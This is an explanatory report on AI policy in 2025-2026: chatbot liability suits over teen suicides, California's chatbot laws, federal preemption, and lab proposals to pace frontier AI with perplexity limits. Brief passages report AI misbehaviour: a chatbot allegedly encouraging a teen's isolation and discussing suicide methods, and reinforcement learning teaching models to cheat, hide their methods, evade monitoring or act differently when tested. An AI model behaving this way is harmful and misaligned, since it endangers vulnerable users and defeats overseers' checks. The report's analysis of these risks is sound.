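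Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University who advised on the November recommendations, have proposed a different arrangement called regulatory markets. The government would set the required outcomes, such as a maximum acceptable risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. Licensed private regulators would compete to develop methods of achieving those outcomes, and each AI company would have to submit to one of them. This could bring in expertise that governments lack, and a regulator with better tests could attract companies by clearing safe models sooner.

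If AI companies choose and pay their regulators, competition could favour lenient regulators, just as it might favour permissive chatbots. The government would need to inspect the regulators' results and withdraw licences from those that let dangerous models through. That is hard when the goal is to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened, because a lax regulator's record looks as clean as a strict one's until the catastrophe occurs.

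### Lawsuits over teenagers and chatbots

SB 53 does not help a family whose child was harmed by a chatbot, because the harm is far below the law's threshold. Such families have sued under ordinary liability law, which can make a company pay for injuries caused by a defective product or by its own carelessness.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot on the company's app, Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead, including claims that the app was a defective product. The judge declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's words were speech protected by the US Constitution. The ruling made similar suits against other companies more credible. In January 2026 Character Technologies and its co-defendant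 Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms.

When Garcia sued, Character.AI announced stricter filters for minors and a pop-up with a suicide helpline. It later gave teenagers a separate model. In October 2025 it said it would end open-ended chat for under-18s, and it did so by November 25. Teenagers could still make stories and videos with the characters.

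The company gave up its main feature for these users, though by its own account they were less than a tenth of the total. The lawsuit was one of several pressures. By then, other families had sued, the Federal Trade Commission had begun an inquiry into chatbot companions, and senators had proposed banning them for minors. Teenagers could move to another app, but competition evidently did not prevent the decision. With so many plaintiffs and officials watching the company, each month it kept the feature on added to its legal risk.

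In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They allege that GPT-4o encouraged his isolation and discussed suicide methods with him. OpenAI denies responsibility and has told the court that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI brought forward the May 2024 launch of GPT-4o to beat a Google announcement by a day, and squeezed months of planned safety tests into a week. If internal records confirm this, it would be stronger evidence of a rival's influence than anything known about the April 2025 update. Liability suits can force a company to hand over such records, but a settlement usually keeps them private.

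A month after the suit, OpenAI introduced controls that let parents link their account to a teenager's, set hours when the teenager could not use ChatGPT, and receive an alert if the system detected acute distress. OpenAI also began sending some sensitive conversations to models that reason before they answer, and developed the age-prediction system that its adult mode would later depend on. Bonta said he was "encouraged" by the company's actions, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

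OpenAI had another reason to please California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. He and Delaware's attorney general were then reviewing its plan to restructure as a for-profit company, and they had written to its board about the safety of children, as Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) points out. Regulators may get changes faster when a company needs their approval than when they can only fine it.

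California then wrote some of these measures into law. SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, covers companion chatbots, which hold humanlike conversations to meet a user's social needs. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if the users could reasonably think otherwise, and must publish and follow a procedure for conversations about suicide. For users they know are minors, operators must also suggest a break at least every three hours and take reasonable steps to block sexually explicit images.

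People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The cost therefore rises with the number of people harmed, and ten thousand successful claims would cost at least $10 million even if no single loss was large. Enforcement of the law does not depend on one official's decision to sue, as it does under SB 53.

Product changes that SB 243 alone produced are hard to find, because Character.AI had already closed its chats to minors and OpenAI had already added parental controls. The law's main effect may be to stop companies from quietly removing such measures when a rival does without them. But its stricter rules apply only to users the operator knows are under 18, so they don't cover minors it takes for adults.

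### Federal policy

The state laws may not last. In December 2025, days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI regulation, National Law Review notes. Since then, the privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt to override state laws, and it argues that no president or agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Congress can override them, however. In March 2026 the White House asked it to do so without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks, Gallagher reports. Such a change would reduce the legal consequences of a risky release for every company at once.

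Members of Congress have since offered more in exchange for suspending state laws on AI development. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June, would suspend them for three years. It would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought it did too little about advanced AI.

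SB 53 and the RAISE Act would probably fall under the suspension. SB 243 might survive, despite the Tech Times headline, because it governs how companies offer a chatbot, not how they develop a model. For frontier developers, the trade would replace two state laws that rely on self-reporting with one that requires outside audits. Whether that would raise or lower the cost of an unsafe release depends on what the auditors could examine and what would happen if they found a breach.

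In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger draft. It would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The government could block a model before it hurt anyone, so the law wouldn't have to rely on a fine large enough to outweigh the profit.

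Neither draft is law. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* reported in December that the House version had not been formally introduced, and the next Congress begins on January 3. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) writes that the midterm elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but doesn't expect them to end the patchwork of state laws.

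Until then, federal review before a release remains voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let government testers examine major new models early, but the testers have no general power to demand a model or to delay or block its release. In June the government intervened another way, using export controls against Fable 5 three days after its launch. Anthropic had to withdraw the model from every customer for nearly three weeks, which did far more damage than any fine available under SB 53 could. But the company had no published standard to meet beforehand, and a rival planning its own launch could not have learned from the episode what would keep its model on sale.

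## Proposals for AI companies to slow down together

A company that holds back alone can lose customers, staff and influence, and no US law yet requires all its rivals to do the same. In the second half of 2026, people at the leading companies began to propose slowing down together. Their proposals range from a letter asking the government for help to a numerical limit on training, but none yet includes a limit that would stop a company from building a particular model.

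### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter to the US government, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they wrote that the companies may be close to automating AI research, after which models could improve faster than anyone can learn to control them. They argued that society may then need time to catch up, but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

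The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI (Jakub Pachocki), Anthropic (Jared Kaplan) and Meta (Shengjia Zhao), and senior safety staff at Google. Within days, the number of signers had reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026).

The letter does not commit anyone to slow down. Its signers want tools that would be ready "if it ever becomes necessary", as Nolan (2026) puts it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI expressed support as a company in similar terms, saying the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

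Even so, the letter may help with a collective action problem. An executive who would slow down if rivals did too has to know that the rivals feel the same way. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to establish such "common knowledge". But signing requires little sacrifice, so a signature is weak evidence of what someone would do if a rival were about to overtake them.

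Critics accused the signers of virtue signalling, of naivety about China and of asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. The last charge is only partly fair, because a company that stops its own work can't make its rivals stop theirs. However, the signers include people who run research at several of the largest companies, and they could have started designing an agreement without waiting for Washington. Schulman wrote that he would like companies to do so.

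### From a letter to a proposed limit

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that it was time to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer and that work on its risks needed time to keep up. Altman and Musk both responded favourably, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026).

The first joint document to follow was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on September 29. It did not slow anyone down. The one-page pact describes four layers of checks on the companies, with roles for outside evaluators and independent board members. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Amodei told reporters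 it was only "a start".

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence (AI more capable than people) may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every frontier company should be willing to promise the same.

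They also argued that cautious companies fall behind without shared rules, citing a further pause at OpenAI in September that they said came "at a real competitive cost". But as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to a company that didn't. They suggested using perplexity as the measure, which Pachocki had proposed eight days earlier.

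### What perplexity measures

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each token that might come next. Suppose that a test text has N tokens and that the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, and so on up to p_N. Then:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

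perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Lower scores are better. Here are two invented models predicting a four-token sentence:

| Actual next token | Weaker model's probability | Stronger model's probability |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| cat | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| sat | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| down | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| **Log-perplexity** | **0.80** | **0.58** |
| **Perplexity** | **2.24** | **1.78** |

A perplexity of 2.24 means that the weaker model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 2.24 equally likely tokens.

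Log-perplexity is the "loss" that developers reduce in pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning in which a model learns to predict text. Predicting the next line of a computer program, for example, is easier for a model that has learned what the program does. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki argues that most other techniques only harness intelligence that comes from pretraining.

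### How a limit would work

Companies would first agree on a log-perplexity limit for training and on what they must achieve before going below it. Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). That is a perplexity of about 2 if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual. If the companies chose 0.70, none of them could train a model below that until they could, for instance, replace today's chain-of-thought monitors with something better. They would then agree on the next limit.

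With this measure, a company could stop before crossing the line, because researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. By contrast, OpenAI learned that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity only by testing a model it had already built.

The companies may not have long to negotiate. Pachocki published scores for 13 OpenAI models on code from the company's codebase that it had kept out of their training. From these scores, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. An improvement of 0.05, which took more than two years at the old rate, now takes about four months.

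The acceleration could partly be a measurement error. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord raised this possibility, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that measurement error explains the acceleration.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4 by publishing the company's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. But Kaplan also argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

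First, it misses what a model learns from reinforcement learning. The Japanese news site oaoage (2026) gives some of Kaplan's figures, which compare loss with AECI, an index of capability on which higher scores are better:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but very different abilities. GPT-4.5 has the best loss of the four but scores below both o1 and o3. OpenAI's own data support Kaplan. Mowshowitz notes that the data show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit on pretraining slightly above GPT-4's level would therefore have allowed most of the progress of those years.

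Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a limit would slow progress. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download, he found that those with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best models overall. If that held for the leading companies, a year's progress would take about 23 months under a limit, with an uncertainty range of 16 to 34 months. He stresses that the result may not transfer, and companies would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning if a limit blocked the other route. He therefore treats halving the speed of progress as the most a limit could achieve.

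Kaplan's second objection is that companies can change the number without changing how dangerous the model is, for example by changing how they set up training or format the test. Even honest comparisons are difficult, because companies split words into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1 in 16. One treats the word as a single token and scores 2.77 on it, while the other splits it into two tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 4, and scores 1.39 per token. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed limit. Companies could fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead. They would also need a common test text, because each company currently tests on its own code, and they would have to keep the text secret so that nobody trained on it.

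Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat or hide its methods when that earns a higher score. This objection is the most serious of the three because a limit that leads companies to build less trustworthy models could leave people worse off, while one that only misses some progress still does some good.

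Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so these objections apply mainly to using perplexity alone. Kaplan wants to combine measures of overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures would catch what perplexity misses, but mostly after a model exists. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently during it.

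Another option is to limit computing power, which both stages of training need. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define which uses should count toward the limit. Because a company could relabel its training runs as safety research or product development, they would rather count some harmless work than miss a disguised training run. But a company could still improve its efficiency and train a better model with the same chips. A perplexity limit captures such improvements in pretraining, so the two limits would work better together than either alone.

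### Whether competitors may agree to wait

An agreement among competitors to delay products may be illegal even if its purpose is safety. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts generally condemn a plain agreement among rivals to fix prices or restrict output without considering its benefits. They judge other agreements by their effect on competition. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous engineering work. Under that ruling, competitors who think competition itself is unsafe have to take that argument to Congress.

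The risk depends on what the companies do. Publishing a loss curve or sharing a method for testing models is fairly safe. A company can also set a limit for itself, and Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as one that companies could adopt individually. But if companies promise one another not to train beyond 0.70, customers could argue that the companies have agreed to sell worse products.

The Associated Press reported in September that Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, and that Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. Both positions are reasonable if they are about different activities. Companies can compare safety tests now, but their lawyers would be right to worry about antitrust law if the companies agreed to a binding limit.

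On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. The subscribers will have difficulty proving this, because similar public statements don't establish an agreement on their own, and OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra only two weeks before the suit. US courts also generally protect competitors who jointly ask the government for regulation, which helps anyone who signed the July letter. Still, even a weak suit may make companies reluctant to talk to each other, because subscribers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses, and a signed limit would give future plaintiffs better evidence.

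Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts consulted by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, also opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would show companies which discussions the authorities consider acceptable, without giving rivals legal cover to discuss prices or launch dates. It would probably be enough for talks about tests and incidents.

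However, guidance does not bind private plaintiffs, so it could not fully protect a joint limit on training. Congress could avoid the problem by setting the limit itself, because companies that obey a law do not need an agreement with one another. In November, Amodei set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

### The Paris Call

On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

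The alerts could be useful because, if one company's model escapes from a test, others can check their own tests for the same weakness. Sharing such a warning also carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing to delay a product. The promise about testing is weaker, because a company in a hurry can decide that outside testing isn't appropriate.

The Paris Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, so it doesn't require any signer to delay a model. The United States and China didn't sign it, although most leading developers are based there. Google and Meta didn't sign either, though they had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier. A signer that delayed a release to arrange outside testing could therefore still lose customers to Google.

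### Checking compliance and punishing a breach

The proposals leave these questions mostly open:

| Proposal | Who would check | If a company breaks ranks | Who is outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nobody, since it contains no promise to slow down | Nothing to break | It asks for an international effort but binds no one |
| White House accord | Outside evaluators and independent board members | Moral pressure, and perhaps later laws | Chinese developers |
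| Paris Call | Outside testers "where appropriate" | No common limit to break | The US, China, Google and Meta |
| OpenAI's limits | Not specified | Not specified | No agreed membership yet |

How quickly others would notice a breach matters as much as the punishment. Suppose the profits in the two-company game are monthly, and both companies have promised to withhold the risky feature. Each earns 10 a month while the promise holds. A company that breaks it earns 14 a month until its rival finds out and offers the feature too, after which each earns 8. If this takes d months, the company that cheated gains 4d compared with keeping the promise, then loses 2 in every later month. Cheating is therefore profitable only if the companies compete for less than 3d months in total. That limit is three months if discovery takes one month, and three years if it takes a year.

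Discovering cheating quickly might still not be enough in AI research, because the calculation assumes that the rival can catch up by cheating too. If a few months of secret progress gave one company a lasting lead, for example because its models had begun to improve themselves, the rival's response would come too late. In that case, inspectors would have to see a training run before it crossed the limit.

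Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to offer this kind of access. Evaluators from several outside organisations would work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic would still invite the evaluators itself, but outsiders would see unreleased models.

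An earlier assessment shows how competition makes coordination harder. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information. The evaluators could publish their main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate worry, but a rival asked to trust the assessment could not check it.

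Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's scores has a similar drawback, since they show competitors where the company stands. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, teams that know one another's strength often take greater risks. Companies could reduce this danger by showing exact figures only to a trusted inspector, who would announce whether each company was within the limit.

### Developers outside the agreement

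A pause that lasts longer than the members' lead lets outsiders overtake them. If the members are eight months ahead, an outsider that keeps its pace will catch up about eight months into the pause. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, which are some months behind the leading American models. American companies might therefore lose little by agreeing among themselves to a short pause, but a pause of several years would probably have to include China.

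Outsiders might slow down too, however, if they rely on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed US official said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, Chinese progress would slow as the gap closed, because there would be no stronger model to copy. The slowdown would be smaller if distillation is only one of several factors.

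Willison reports that Amodei has called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations" and warned of authoritarian governments building stronger models than the US. Limiting distillation could give American companies more time to pause. But it also makes a wider agreement harder to reach, since the Chinese government has little reason to join if it believes the purpose is to keep China behind. The signers of the July letter wanted an international effort, but they made their only request to the US government and did not explain what would persuade China to join.

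Outsiders would also weaken the agreement, because each member could cite a careless outsider as a reason to loosen its own limit. OpenAI's safety framework already allows the company to loosen its safeguards for this reason. The companies would have to decide in advance how close an outsider must come to matching them before they can loosen the limit, and who judges whether it has.

### Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders

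Some critics suspect the leading companies want to slow down because they are ahead. Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse. But he points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown, and he questions whether the industry should police itself. Rules that the leaders help write could require audits that a new company can't afford. An agreement to slow down could also save the leaders a lot of money on training while they kept charging for their existing models.

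Unlike a fixed cost, a limit on capability stops the strongest company first. Suppose the leader reaches the limit in January and its rival is six months behind. If both obey, the rival catches up in July. A company that wanted only to protect its lead would do better to ask for rules that bind newcomers while they are still behind. The leader would keep its customers and data centres, though, so it might still gain from the limit if those matter more to its profits than having the best model.

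Publishing a loss curve also gives competitors useful information, and Amodei's warnings could have frightened investors weeks before Anthropic's share sale. Accepting these downsides is some evidence of sincerity, but they are modest compared with those of stopping a training run while a rival continues.

The suspicion is therefore a good reason not to let the companies design the limit alone, but it is a poor reason to reject a limit altogether. A limit would protect the leading companies much less if it covered models they use only internally, exempted weaker developers from costly requirements and gave outsiders the power to enforce it. OpenAI's proposal meets the first condition in principle, because Pachocki wants to limit development as well as release. The company has not yet said who would enforce the limit.
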